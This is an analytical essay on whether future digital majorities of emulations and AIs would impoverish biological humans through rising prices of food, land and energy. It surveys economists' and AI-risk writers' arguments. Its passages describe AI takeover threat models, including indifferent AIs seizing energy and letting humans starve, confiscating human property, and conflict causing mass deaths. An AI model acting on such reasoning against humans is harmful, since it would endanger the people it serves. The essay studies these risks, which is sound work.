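# Would Digital Majorities Bother to Squeeze Biological Humans Through the Price of Necessities?

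## What would a price squeeze on biological humans be?

A digital mind runs on computing hardware and can earn, own and trade. It could be an emulation of one person's brain or an artificial intelligence. If digital minds became cheap to run, they might outnumber biological humans and do most of the economy's work. They would then be a digital majority, made up of many separate agents with separate budgets. Biological humans would have little labour worth selling. They would live on what they owned and spend part of it on necessities, meaning whatever a human body needs to stay alive: food, water, energy, shelter, and breathable, temperate surroundings.

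A price squeeze is a lasting rise in the price of necessities relative to human income, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone intends it. It could happen because prices double while incomes stay the same, or because incomes halve while prices stay the same. In a squeeze, humans could keep legal ownership of all their property and still lose most of its purchasing power.

### Hanson's emulation economy

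Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has described such an economy in the most detail. A brain emulation starts with a scan of a person's brain, fine enough to record its cells and their connections. A computer then runs a model of each cell, and if the models are good enough, the emulation behaves as the original person would.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains how copying could push down wages, using the example of an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy's wage would cover some minimum standard of living. As long as contract lawyers earn more than that minimum, a new copy can support itself and even repay a loan for its hardware. She therefore keeps copying until the wage in her trade falls to about the lowest that any one such lawyer will accept. The wage would fall even if most emulations refused to be copied, as long as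 the willing ones were too numerous to conspire to keep wages up.

Hanson said in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that wages would fall to the sum of three costs: renting and running the hardware, training one emulation for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. The training cost per copy would be tiny with enough copies. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and there are a billion copies, it comes to a tenth of a cent each. That leaves mostly the cost of hardware, and if hardware is cheap, wages would be far below what a human needs to survive.

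Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, puts the emulation population in the trillions, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people. They would live in a few hot, dense cities, and their economy would double every month or faster. Ordinary humans would control most of the rest of the Earth and retire comfortably on their investments in the emulation economy. Hanson hopes emulations would leave them in peace, much as people today leave retirees in peace.

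Humans would have to retire. In the growth model from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first make human labour more valuable by doing the few jobs that suit them best, and lower wages only later, when they have taken over enough jobs. Emulations would reach that later stage quickly because they closely resemble humans. Hanson explained in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that two very different kinds of worker can each find jobs where they are the better choice, but an emulation that beats humans at some jobs probably beats them at nearly all, as cars now beat horses at nearly all transport.

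In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expected that people who own real estate, or businesses that build and supply the machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, so even a small part of it would pay for a comfortable life. Humans without assets, insurance or charity could starve. *What the Future Holds*, a commentary on Hanson, uses the slogan "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning that humans get the rising abundance that the economist Julian Simon predicted, while the machines get the subsistence wages that Thomas Malthus predicted for everybody.

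Hanson based all this on emulations because he expected them within about a century and thought ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to do almost every job. His AI forecast now looks much too slow. But he reached the same conclusion about human incomes for a world of ordinary robots, so the question of a squeeze does not depend on brain scanning.

### Why wages might not cover living costs

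A more general version of the wage argument comes from Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats as the knowledge of how to turn raw computing power into every kind of useful work. For each task he writes

X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of the task that gets done, L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the computing power that goes into it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Once there is enough computing power about, machines do at least part of every task that growth depends on. An extra worker is then worth exactly the α units of computing power that he or she frees for other uses. If one unit of computing power yields A of output, the wage settles at A times α, counted for the most compute-hungry task the worker can do.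 People in jobs that machines have not taken over earn less than the replacement cost, since otherwise someone would automate the job.

Suppose the computing power that does a bookkeeper's job rents for $2,000 a year, and a human needs $5,000 a year for necessities. No employer will pay a human bookkeeper more than $2,000, so the bookkeeper cannot live on the wage.

Restrepo also finds that labour's share of output tends to zero, because the number of humans and the computing power needed to replace each one are both limited, while total computing power keeps growing. He estimates that replacing one person would take 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, and cites an estimate that total capacity could eventually reach 10^54. At the top of his range, the labour of ten billion people would equal about one part in 10^26 of that capacity.

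A vanishing share of a growing total can still be a decent wage. Restrepo proves that in his model the sum of all human wages never falls below its level before AGI, although some workers lose. He reasons that a group of workers could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce in the old way, earning what they earned before. Because a competitive economy arranges production efficiently, separating them cannot raise total output, so they must already be producing, and earning, at least as much as they would on their own.

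The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People behind the wall would also need fields, water and electricity, and they would have to bid for these against the AGI economy. Restrepo concedes that the argument then fails. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He also says that the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce factors would still rise. That would be good for a human who owns land, but we can infer little from it about how a human who owns nothing would fare.

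The claim that wages may not cover living costs also depends on some scarce input that machines and human bodies both need. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) identifies land and energy as such inputs. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He notes that this is a forecast about wages, and that dividends, welfare payments or charity could still keep people comfortable.

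The opposite objection is that machines may never learn to do everything. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, kept Restrepo's set-up but supposed that some essential physical work can never be automated, or that computing power stops growing. Labour then keeps a fixed share of income. If physical work can be automated but takes far more computing power, the fall in labour's share is only delayed. In Bara's worked example, that share drops to a half after about 12 years, when machines take over cognitive work, and stays near there until they can take over physical work at about year 92. The length of the delay depends heavily on his assumption that computing power grows by 22% a year. If it doubled every year, the same formula would give about 27 years.

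### What a doubling of prices would cost

A human with nothing but labour to sell could therefore be unable to afford necessities even at today's prices. Someone who has capital is a harder test of a price squeeze. Our reference person has no wage, owns $500,000 of capital that earns 5% a year after inflation, and needs $5,000 a year for necessities when suppliers sell them at cost. The capital brings in $25,000 a year, and necessities take a fifth of that.

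If the price of necessities permanently doubles, the same basket costs $10,000 a year, $5,000 more than before. To cover the extra $5,000 a year from capital that earns 5%, the person has to set aside $5,000 ÷ 0.05 = $100,000, a fifth of everything they own. Their account balance hasn't changed, but they are exactly as badly off as if someone had taken $100,000 from it and prices had stayed the same.

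Dividing by 0.05 assumes that capital earns 5% a year, and a higher return would lower the capital cost of a squeeze. At 10%, the same doubling would cost $50,000. In Hanson's economy returns would be enormously higher, so a one-off doubling of food prices would hardly matter. The reference person is therefore a cautious case, unless food prices rise as fast as the economy. A high return would then not show that the person could keep up with the cost of living.

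The sum also assumes that the person keeps buying the same amount. Economists measure how far buyers cut back by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. If a cinema raises its prices by 10% and sells 15% fewer tickets, the elasticity is 1.5. Elasticity is low for necessities such as water because people cannot go without them. This makes necessities well suited to a squeeze, whether deliberate or not.

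### Three routes to dear necessities

A supplier can add a markup, which is the part of a price that exceeds the cost of supply. If an airport kiosk spends $1 in total to put a bottle of water on the shelf and charges $4, the markup is $3. This route requires some intent, because somebody has to choose the higher price, and it also requires that rivals fail to undercut that price. But the seller may want only revenue and have no view about whether humans ought to exist.

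Prices can also rise because supply becomes more expensive. The cost of supply includes the seller's bills and also opportunity cost, which is what an input would earn in its best other use. If a baker owns her shop outright and could let it to a phone company for $3,000 a month, she has to earn that $3,000 from bread or she would do better to close. The same applies to a wheat field that would earn more under solar panels. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which region after region gives up farming because panels and machinery pay better, and human food supplies dwindle. This can happen without any farmer wishing people harm or charging more than cost.

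Scarcity rent is income paid to the owner of something whose supply cannot be expanded, such as land. When a railway station opens next to a field, the field's rent goes up although its owner has done nothing. To the buyer, scarcity rent feels just like a markup, since in both cases the price exceeds what the seller had to spend. A new kiosk across the hall can compete away the markup on water, but nobody can add a second field in the same spot, so a new bidder only pushes the rent higher.

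The remaining route is through law and taxes. A legislature might tax every plot of land according to its most valuable use, so that a retired human would owe as much for a vegetable garden as a data centre would owe for the same ground. Or it might set a standard for the water supply that suits cooling systems and makes drinking water expensive. Legislators would have to pass such a law deliberately, but their aim could be an ordinary one, such as raising revenue or getting land into productive use, and the harm to humans could be a side effect.

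A price squeeze differs from expropriation, which means taking property from its owner by force or by a change of law. Expropriation has a taker and a moment when the property changes hands. A markup also has a taker, but the human agrees to each purchase and can look for another seller. When the cost of supply rises, there may be no taker at all, and some humans gain. If the reference person's $500,000 is in farmland, for example, a rise in land prices raises their income as well as their food bill. Taxes come closest to expropriation. A levy that takes a tenth of what a plot could earn is an ordinary tax, but one that takes nearly all of it leaves the owner with little more than a deed and could fairly be called expropriation.

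### The arguments to test

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes relative disempowerment, where humans keep their purchasing power but command a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs in a society that is rich overall. The human wealth share, the fraction of all wealth that biological humans own, measures only the relative kind. It could fall to a millionth while the reference person still eats well on $25,000 a year. A price squeeze is one way relative disempowerment could become absolute.

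Two arguments suggest that digital majorities would not squeeze biological humans through prices. Hanson argues that human property would be such a small part of the total that emulations, who could easily buy the rest of the Earth, "don't care enough to bother". Digital suppliers would also compete with each other, so a seller who charged humans well above cost would lose them to a cheaper one.

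There are still three reasons to worry. A loss too small to notice in any one year can use up a stock of wealth over many years. Digital minds might, through mere indifference to humans, let prices reach a level they would never have set out of malice. And digital industry would use the same land and energy that people need for food, so necessities could become expensive even if every supplier sold at cost.

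## Would human wealth be too small a share to be worth taking?

Hanson's argument that emulations would not bother to squeeze humans depends on human property being a tiny part of the total. But digital minds could outnumber humans a thousand to one and still own less than humans do. Humans' share of wealth depends on how fast human and digital fortunes grow, and for how long.

### How fast the share could shrink

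Call the total wealth of biological humans H and the total wealth of digital minds D. If human wealth grows at a steady rate g_h and digital wealth at g_d, then after t years

H/D = (H₀/D₀) × exp((g_h − g_d)t)

where H₀ and D₀ are the starting amounts and exp is the exponential function, which describes continuous compounding. Only the gap between the two rates matters. If both rates rose by ten points, everybody would get richer faster and the ratio would follow the same path as before.

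Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth, so that H/D is 9, and their wealth grows five percentage points a year more slowly than digital wealth. They are down to 10% when the ratio reaches 1/9, which is an 81-fold fall. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, and 4.39 ÷ 0.05 is about 88 years. Other gaps give these times, all from a start of 90%:

| Growth gap per year | Years to 10% | Years to 1% | Years to one millionth |
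|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 439 | 679 | 1,601 |
| 5 points | 88 | 136 | 320 |
| 50 points | 9 | 14 | 32 |

Hanson's emulation economy doubles every month, so the gap in growth rates could be far larger than 50 percentage points. If digital wealth doubled every month and human wealth every two months, the human share of wealth would fall from 90% to 10% in about 13 months and to a millionth in under four years.

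But human wealth would also grow 81-fold during those 13 months. Mechanize relies on this kind of absolute growth in *Life after work*, where it agrees with Hanson that even a small holding of capital would pay for a comfortable retirement. Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate all work, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Human wealth may lag partly because humans spend some of it. Wealth grows at its rate of return minus the fraction its owner spends each year. Our reference person earns 5% and spends 1% of the capital on necessities, which leaves at most 4% growth. If they spend the whole $25,000, their wealth doesn't grow, while that of a digital owner who holds the same assets and reinvests everything grows 5% a year. If all humans spent their whole return, their share would follow the middle row of the table, though each of them would still own $500,000.

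Humans might also hold the wrong assets. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren (2024) points out that factories in the industrial revolution earned much more than land and were far easier to expand, so industrialists soon overtook landowners despite starting with less. He expects AI to bring new kinds of capital, such as ownership of minds or computing power, with the same advantage over what people own today. But landowners could buy shares in factories, and humans could buy shares in data centres. The comparison suggests that humans who don't buy in early could fall behind, but it doesn't show that humans must earn less.

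Heavy saving by digital minds would not widen the gap by itself. The economist Philip Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that each extra unit of capital slightly lowers the return on the rest, just as a third hammer is less useful to someone with two hands. Digital savers would therefore reduce the return humans earn on their capital, but they would reduce their own return by the same amount if they held the same assets.

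There is also reason to doubt that the human share of wealth would fall at all. Most emulations in Hanson's scenario earn only enough to rent their hardware, so they can't save. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a paper on taxes and transfers, predicts that nearly all income will eventually go to owners of capital. A digital mind with no capital would then be as poor as a human with none. For the human share to become tiny, some digital minds must own capital and reinvest what it earns.

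Hanson offers two reassurances, that human investments would keep up with the economy and that human property would be too small to tempt anybody. These are in tension, because if human wealth kept pace with total wealth, the human share would not shrink. They fit together only if human wealth grows quickly, but more slowly than the total for long enough that the human share becomes small.

### While humans still own most things

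Some of the confusion comes from treating humans' share of the population as their share of wealth. In an exchange with Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, Hanson wrote of the "tiny fraction" of future humans who are not robots and who might keep a high standard of living. Caplan explained on Econlib that they could do so because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. In that scenario, humans would be a tiny fraction of the population but own a very large fraction of the property.

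Having little worth taking therefore protects humans least at the start, when their share of wealth is largest. In a 2016 Econlib piece, Caplan wrote that machines would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. But in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he expects humans to stay in charge of politics and business only if digital minds have a robot-like psychology. If they are psychologically like people, he thinks they will probably do terrible things to the first humans they meet, because they would vastly outnumber a group that holds most of the wealth and contributes nothing.

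Caplan also argues that because emulations would live through years in a single day, even a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would build up to a large risk within one human generation. He gives no figure, but if emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans, a thousand of their generations would pass in 25 calendar years. A 0.1% chance of conflict in each would then give a cumulative chance of about 63%. This assumes that the risk in each generation is independent and the same size. A settlement that has lasted a hundred generations might well be safer than a new one, so the true total could be much lower.

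Humans would also be partly protected in those years because they would own most of the sellers. If humans own 90% of the farms and power companies, then 90 cents of every dollar of markup on food and electricity comes back to humans as profit. A squeeze would then mostly move money from some humans to others, though it would hurt the reference person if their capital were invested elsewhere. Once humans own only 10% of the suppliers, 90 cents of each dollar of markup goes to digital owners. So markups transfer wealth away from humans as a group most effectively in the later period, when Hanson expects nobody to bother squeezing them.

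Ownership offers no such protection against taxes. In *Em Redistribution*, Hanson expects that if humans and emulations shared an ordinary system of redistribution, money would flow from humans to emulations overall, even if no one disliked humans, because in purely financial terms a typical emulation would be poorer than the poorest human. Tax rates can also rise abruptly. Hanson notes that the top marginal rate in the United States went from 15% to 67% in 1917, during the First World War, and he suggests that redistribution within emulation cities might also depend on how often they fight large, expensive wars. In the early period, humans would thus be the obvious people to tax, and they would have to rely for protection on political power or a general reluctance to tamper with property.

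### When a squeeze is worth the trouble

Now suppose the early years have passed and the human share is tiny. The smallness argument then amounts to a simple inequality. A squeeze happens only if

G > A + E + T

where G is the gain from it, A is the cost of the attention it takes to plan and run it, E is the cost of enforcement, and T is the cost of lost trust. Guive Assadi, for example, argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AIs who relied on the same property system as humans would not steal from them, since theft would undermine a system that is worth a great deal to the AIs.

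A defender of the argument can appeal to the limits of attention. If the economy grows a thousandfold while human spending stays the same, an hour spent squeezing humans could instead go to customers who spend a thousand times as much. A surgeon who earns $500 an hour doesn't give up an afternoon to return a $20 shirt. On this view, an hour of attention can earn more elsewhere as the economy grows, while the gain from squeezing humans stays the same, so exploiting them eventually isn't worth anyone's time.

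If ten billion people each spend $5,000 a year on necessities, the market for them is worth $50 trillion. In an economy that produces $100,000 trillion a year, nearly a thousand times current world output, that is one part in two thousand. A 1% markup on necessities would bring in $500 billion a year, even though that is only five millionths of output, a share that sounds small enough for a civilisation to overlook.

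Sellers would keep almost all of that gain even though customers would buy slightly less. With a price elasticity of 0.2, a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 0.2%, which reduces the $500 billion gain by about $1 billion. Enforcement costs next to nothing, since people who need to eat will pay a markup and nobody has to seize their property.

Separate suppliers, not a digital majority acting as one, would set the price of bread, and each would compare its own gain with its own costs. If a million equal suppliers shared the market, a markup worth $500 billion a year would bring each of them $500,000. That extra profit would be a negligible part of world output, but the supplier would have no reason to care about that. Bakers today care about their takings even though these are a negligible part of world trade. A few drug companies have found it worthwhile to raise the price of old medicines that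 only a few thousand patients take.

Cheap digital labour makes smaller gains worth pursuing. Suppose a supplier employs a full-time specialist to work out how to charge humans 1% more. A human specialist on $100,000 a year pays off only if the supplier sells at least $10 million of necessities a year, enough for 2,000 people at $5,000 each. If the computing power for a digital specialist rents for $2,000 a year, sales to 40 people are enough. If it rents for $20, the supplier could profitably assign a specialist to each customer to study how much that person will pay, because 1% of $5,000 is $50.

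The surgeon keeps the $20 shirt because there is only one of her, but a supplier in Hanson's economy can pay for another copy of a specialist to study human customers. It doesn't have to pull a mind off a more valuable job, which answers the defender's possible objection that the specialist must have something better to do. The hardware could do other things, but the rent already includes that opportunity cost.

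A tiny share of wealth gives humans some protection against targeted measures that need many minds to act together. A legislature can consider only so many bills, and a special tax that would raise five millionths of output might never reach a vote. A conspiracy of a million suppliers might not be worth the effort either, since each would have to watch the others. A tiny share gives much less protection against ordinary pricing, where each supplier can act alone, and against general laws such as a uniform land tax, which a legislature could pass without thinking about humans.

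### Arnault's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has attacked the smallness argument in a more extreme setting. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he responds to the claim that superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines that they surround the Sun with a Dyson shell of solar collectors. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the builders would give up that fraction of their energy if they left a hole in the shell for sunlight to reach the Earth.

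Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had a fortune of about $170 billion. The same fraction of it is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can easily afford it. If he did send it, it would be because he wanted to, and the size of his fortune would explain very little.

Readers objected that Arnault does give money to charity. Yudkowsky doesn't deny it, but says the analogy covers only spending on goals that are not Arnault's own. He adds that even if Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them. There are far more possible things to fund than that, and a rich mind with no particular interest in humans has no more reason to spend on them than on anything else.

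*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Nate Soares, addresses why an AI would consume the living things on Earth for energy when the Sun has so much more. Soares answers that an indifferent AI can take both, as long as the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract. The same test applies to the price squeeze, so a supplier has reason to take $500,000 if getting it costs less than that, however small the sum is relative to the rest of the economy.

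Yudkowsky makes a similar point to the one about separate suppliers. He writes that many individuals would leave a $20 note in the street, but if a quirk of the market leaves a billion dollars free for the taking, someone will try to take it. Even if nearly every digital supplier were too content to bother squeezing humans, the few who were not could still try to take the $500 billion.

The analogy is less exact for humans who own property. Yudkowsky compares humanity's hope of trading for sunlight to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault may like the cookie, but he won't pay $77 if he can get one more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky is responding to people who often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, the goods are hot dogs and buns. The two countries need 76 hours of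 work in total if each makes 30 of both for itself, but only 70 if each makes more of what it does relatively well and they trade. But the example assumes that both countries' workers go on existing, and it doesn't show that feeding a worker is the most profitable use of the food.

That is a good answer to people who expect to live by selling their labour. But the reference person expects to live on dividends, and a seller of sunlight has no reason to refuse money that came from dividends. If humans receive more than about 4.5 parts in ten billion of all income, they could in principle outbid everyone else for the light that falls on the Earth, without needing gifts from anybody.

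If the whole economy runs on sunlight, the price of sunlight rises with the size of the economy, so what humans can buy depends on their share of total income. Mechanize's retired human, by contrast, can ignore a shrinking share as long as bread costs the same number of dollars. On the path with a five-point gap, the human share falls below 4.5 parts in ten billion after about 474 years. If human wealth doubles every two months and digital wealth every month, this takes less than six years. These figures are only a rough guide because they rest on the assumptions that income is proportional to wealth and that all income comes from sunlight.

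The analogy also depends on the default outcome. The Earth loses its sunlight unless the builder of a Dyson shell makes an effort to leave a hole in it, whereas customers avoid a markup unless a supplier makes an effort to add one. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies most directly to land and energy that go to the highest bidder by default, and somewhat less to a seller who would have to think of a higher price and charge it.

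### How little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* He accepts that an AI with no concern for humans might kill them for resources, but estimates that this would increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more than that gain.

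Christiano thinks advanced AIs would probably care a little about the civilisation that made them. Humanity as a whole would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on things that do it no good, such as treating fictional characters well or showing respect to gods it is fairly sure don't exist. He expects the preferences of advanced AIs to be messy too, and he sees many ways they could develop some concern for their makers.

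In the economy of $100,000 trillion, forgoing a 1% markup on human necessities would take five millionths of output, and giving ten billion people all their necessities for free would take one part in two thousand. Christiano's fractions, a billionth and a trillionth, would be much too small to cover either. A billionth of output is only $100 million a year, or one cent per human, and a trillionth is a thousandth of a cent per human. For a billionth of output to cover $50 trillion of necessities, the economy would have to be 500,000 times larger, with necessities at the same price. Christiano has in mind a civilisation that can use the resources of space. Before then, sparing humans takes noticeably more goodwill.

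The smaller the share of wealth humans own, the less a digital majority gains by taking it and the less it gives up by leaving it alone. If humans own a millionth of the total, both amounts are trivial by comparison, and what digital minds want matters more than what they stand to gain. We therefore can't predict from the size of the share alone whether they will take it. Indifference, however, favors taking, because a supplier with no feelings about humans will take the $500,000.

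Soares disagrees with Christiano about how likely an AI is to care slightly about humans. He thinks that getting an AI to care even a little, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its own values, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values altogether. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he compares this to people who want to preserve nature and would end up changing it, for instance to stop wild animals suffering, until they had a facsimile of the original. A digital majority with that sort of concern might think it kind to deal with expensive food by scanning everyone and running them as emulations, which don't eat.

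Christiano and Soares were arguing about AIs that have seized control and whose values nobody chose. Emulations would start with human memories and attachments, and many would remember having parents who were biological humans, so they are much more likely than those AIs to begin with some concern for humans. But the same psychology makes Caplan's worry about group hatred more plausible, and persecuting humans may take as few resources as sparing them.

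Rivals also have more to lose by showing concern for humans. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, and he considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to society as a whole, but it could lose one side in a war everything. Something similar may be true in business. Suppliers could give up $500 billion with little effect on the digital economy as a whole, but a supplier that gave up its $500,000 might lose ground to one that didn't.

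On the other hand, concern for humans doesn't have to be common or come from the suppliers. If one part in two thousand of output would pay for everything humans need, then one digital mind in a thousand could pay for this if each gave away half of an average income. These minds would need capital, since the typical emulation in Hanson's scenario has nothing to spare. A few generous owners could keep humans fed even if nearly everyone else in the market was indifferent. They could do much less about a tax or a land law, because they would have only one vote in a thousand.

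## Would raising prices carry the penalties that deter confiscation?

Digital minds that don't care about humans might still leave human property alone to protect their own. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* allows that an AI might also spare a human's property if the human would produce enough with it. A retired human produces nothing, so the deterrent has to come from the penalties for stealing, and the largest penalty could be lost trust.

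### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the start-up Mechanize, asks why the rest of the United States doesn't confiscate Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because confiscation would make every other owner wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

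Assadi's historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government nationalised industry without compensation and took crops from peasants. He said on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse. The Alaska example is ambiguous too. Other Americans may hold back partly because they would each gain little, since $1 trillion shared among some 340 million people is about $3,000 each.

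Hanson made a similar argument in 2009 in the Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, which compares choosing which robots to live among with choosing a country to retire in. A retiree doesn't need to share the locals' values as long as they respect her property. If the same law keeps the peace among robots and between robots and humans, he expects humans to live long and well on their "retirement income". In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, also on Overcoming Bias, he explains why robots would hesitate to make an exception for humans. Once a majority has united to prey on one small group, it can do so again more easily, and everyone else has more reason to fear being "eaten". A group with many ties to the rest of society would also hear of the plan early, retaliate, and suggest other victims.

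The same fear supports Hanson's hope that emulations would treat humans as retirees. Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), called this argument much weaker than it looks. One weakness is that workers today expect to retire, while no emulation expects to become a biological human. Hanson answers, in a passage reproduced under the title *Futurist Cinema*, that emulations also retire and would then be vulnerable in much the same ways as humans.

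Hanson told MIT IDE that an emulation has a useful career of perhaps a century of subjective time, after which it must retire to a slower speed. A typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human, so its century lasts only about five weeks on the calendar. However, most emulations in his scenario are copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire. A copy that expects to end within hours has no retirement of its own to protect, although its longer-lived relatives might.

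### Would the strong expect to become obsolete?

Assadi extends the retirement argument to AIs in general. He imagines a ladder with humans at the bottom, followed by weak "A" AIs, middling "B" AIs, and strong "C" AIs at the top. If the Bs and Cs confiscated human property, the As would see that they could be next.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP in February 2026, objected that confiscation has an obvious stopping point. The As still do useful work and humans don't, so the others could take only from unproductive owners. Assadi replied that the As will also become useless when better AIs replace them, and will then live on their savings as humans do. The same goes for the Bs and Cs if progress continues. Any AI that expects to outlive its usefulness has reason to oppose a rule that only workers may own things.

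Filan then supposed that progress stops, with the best possible AIs, which will never be obsolete, doing 60% of the work and weaker AIs doing the other 40%. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might respond to a confiscation with something like a general strike, or at least demand higher wages for the danger. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the hardware. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy their computers first, and that the economy would probably still need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so someone would have to rebuild them.

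The strike is the weaker of Assadi's two replies, since it requires AIs to accept losses over what happened to somebody else. His point about obsolescence relies only on self-interest, but owners must think that the line between humans and digital minds might move. Assadi says it might, because "humans versus AIs" is only one of many ways to divide a society in which mixed groups of humans and AIs have long done business together. He admits that none of this would restrain a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that rapidly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer needed anyone else's trust.

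### Protection through work

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also argue that AIs should have property and contract rights, but for a different reason. They model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or leave the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

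Enforceable contracts let the two sides trade repeatedly. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. This assumes that both value later gains as much as immediate ones, and a player who valued them less would need more trades. The total can keep growing only if humans always have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that selling resources protects humans only until the resources have changed hands, so their long-run argument relies on human labour.

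Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that an AI's time on a computer chip could be too valuable to spend on maintaining server racks, even if it did the job better than a human. That depends on whether AIs are short of chips or energy. Human workers need energy but not chips, so an AI that was short of chips could gain by hiring them. An AI that was short of energy would do better to maintain its own racks, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

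Assadi's argument still works when human labour is worthless, so it better fits humans who live off their property. But Salib and Goldstein's account gives a clearer reason why someone would oppose higher prices. An employer that needs a human technician must pay enough to keep the technician alive, so expensive food would raise the employer's costs and give it a reason to object. Nobody has the same reason to object when a retired shareholder can't afford food.

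### Taking part instead of everything

Filan also questioned whether the choice was between taking everything and taking nothing. Strong countries have often taken part of what weaker ones owned, and presumably this sometimes benefited them. Assadi agreed, and gave the example of American policy towards Indian tribes. Thomas Jefferson planned to offer tribes ploughs and training in modern farming in exchange for most of their land, on the theory that farmers would need perhaps a tenth as much land as hunters. Assadi calls this a "semi-coerced sale", and thinks it was economically rational but unjust. Andrew Jackson later broke the government's treaties and took the land that the Cherokees and others had kept. Assadi considers that irrational even in selfish terms, because it gave tribes further west good reason to fight instead of negotiate.

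Jefferson's method was close to a price squeeze. In an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, he wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because people who couldn't pay would give up land instead. They would have agreed to both the purchases and the land sales.

Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one AI takes some human property and the others then have less reason to hold back. Each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of deciding to take property, but among a thousand AIs these chances could add up to near certainty that at least one would, as in Caplan's worry about repeated conflict. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

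Filan asked Assadi about outcomes on the scale of human extinction or slavery. Assadi put the remaining risk at 5% to 10% if AIs receive property rights, and at about twice that if they don't. His main concern was a single AI that rapidly overtakes everyone else. The estimate therefore doesn't cover a price squeeze that leaves humans alive but poor. It also excludes ordinary confiscation, because Assadi expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property.

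### Why a price rise sets no precedent

Owners fear confiscation because it shows that the rules have changed, but the rules have always allowed sellers to raise prices. If a baker raises the price of a loaf from $3 to $6, the customer still owns her savings, and a digital investor who hears about it learns nothing about whether the courts will protect its shares.

Alaska illustrates the difference between raising prices and confiscation. The other states have never confiscated it, but since 1920 federal law has required goods shipped by sea between American ports to travel on American-built ships, which cost far more than foreign ones. Alaskans get much of their food by sea and bear part of the extra cost, though economists disagree about how large that part is. The law has not made homeowners in states such as Ohio worry that their own property could be taken.

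Hanson makes the same distinction in *Prefer Law to Values*, where he lists low prices and protection from predation as separate things a retiree wants. A shared law guarantees only the protection. He also warns that you should dislike neighbours who want the same crowded goods as you, such as hiking trails. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, gives the example of sea views, which become harder to afford when other people who like them get rich. He treats this as separate from survival, which he thinks modest savings and secure property rights could ensure. But two groups can also compete for a field that could hold either wheat or solar panels, and being outbid for wheat matters far more than being outbid for a view.

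One of Assadi's comparisons has the same limit. He observes that a man who sells ice cream on a beach is safe from expropriation by Amazon, although Amazon is vastly more sophisticated. But the law that stops Amazon from taking his cart doesn't stop a richer business from offering the beach's owner twice what the man pays for his spot.

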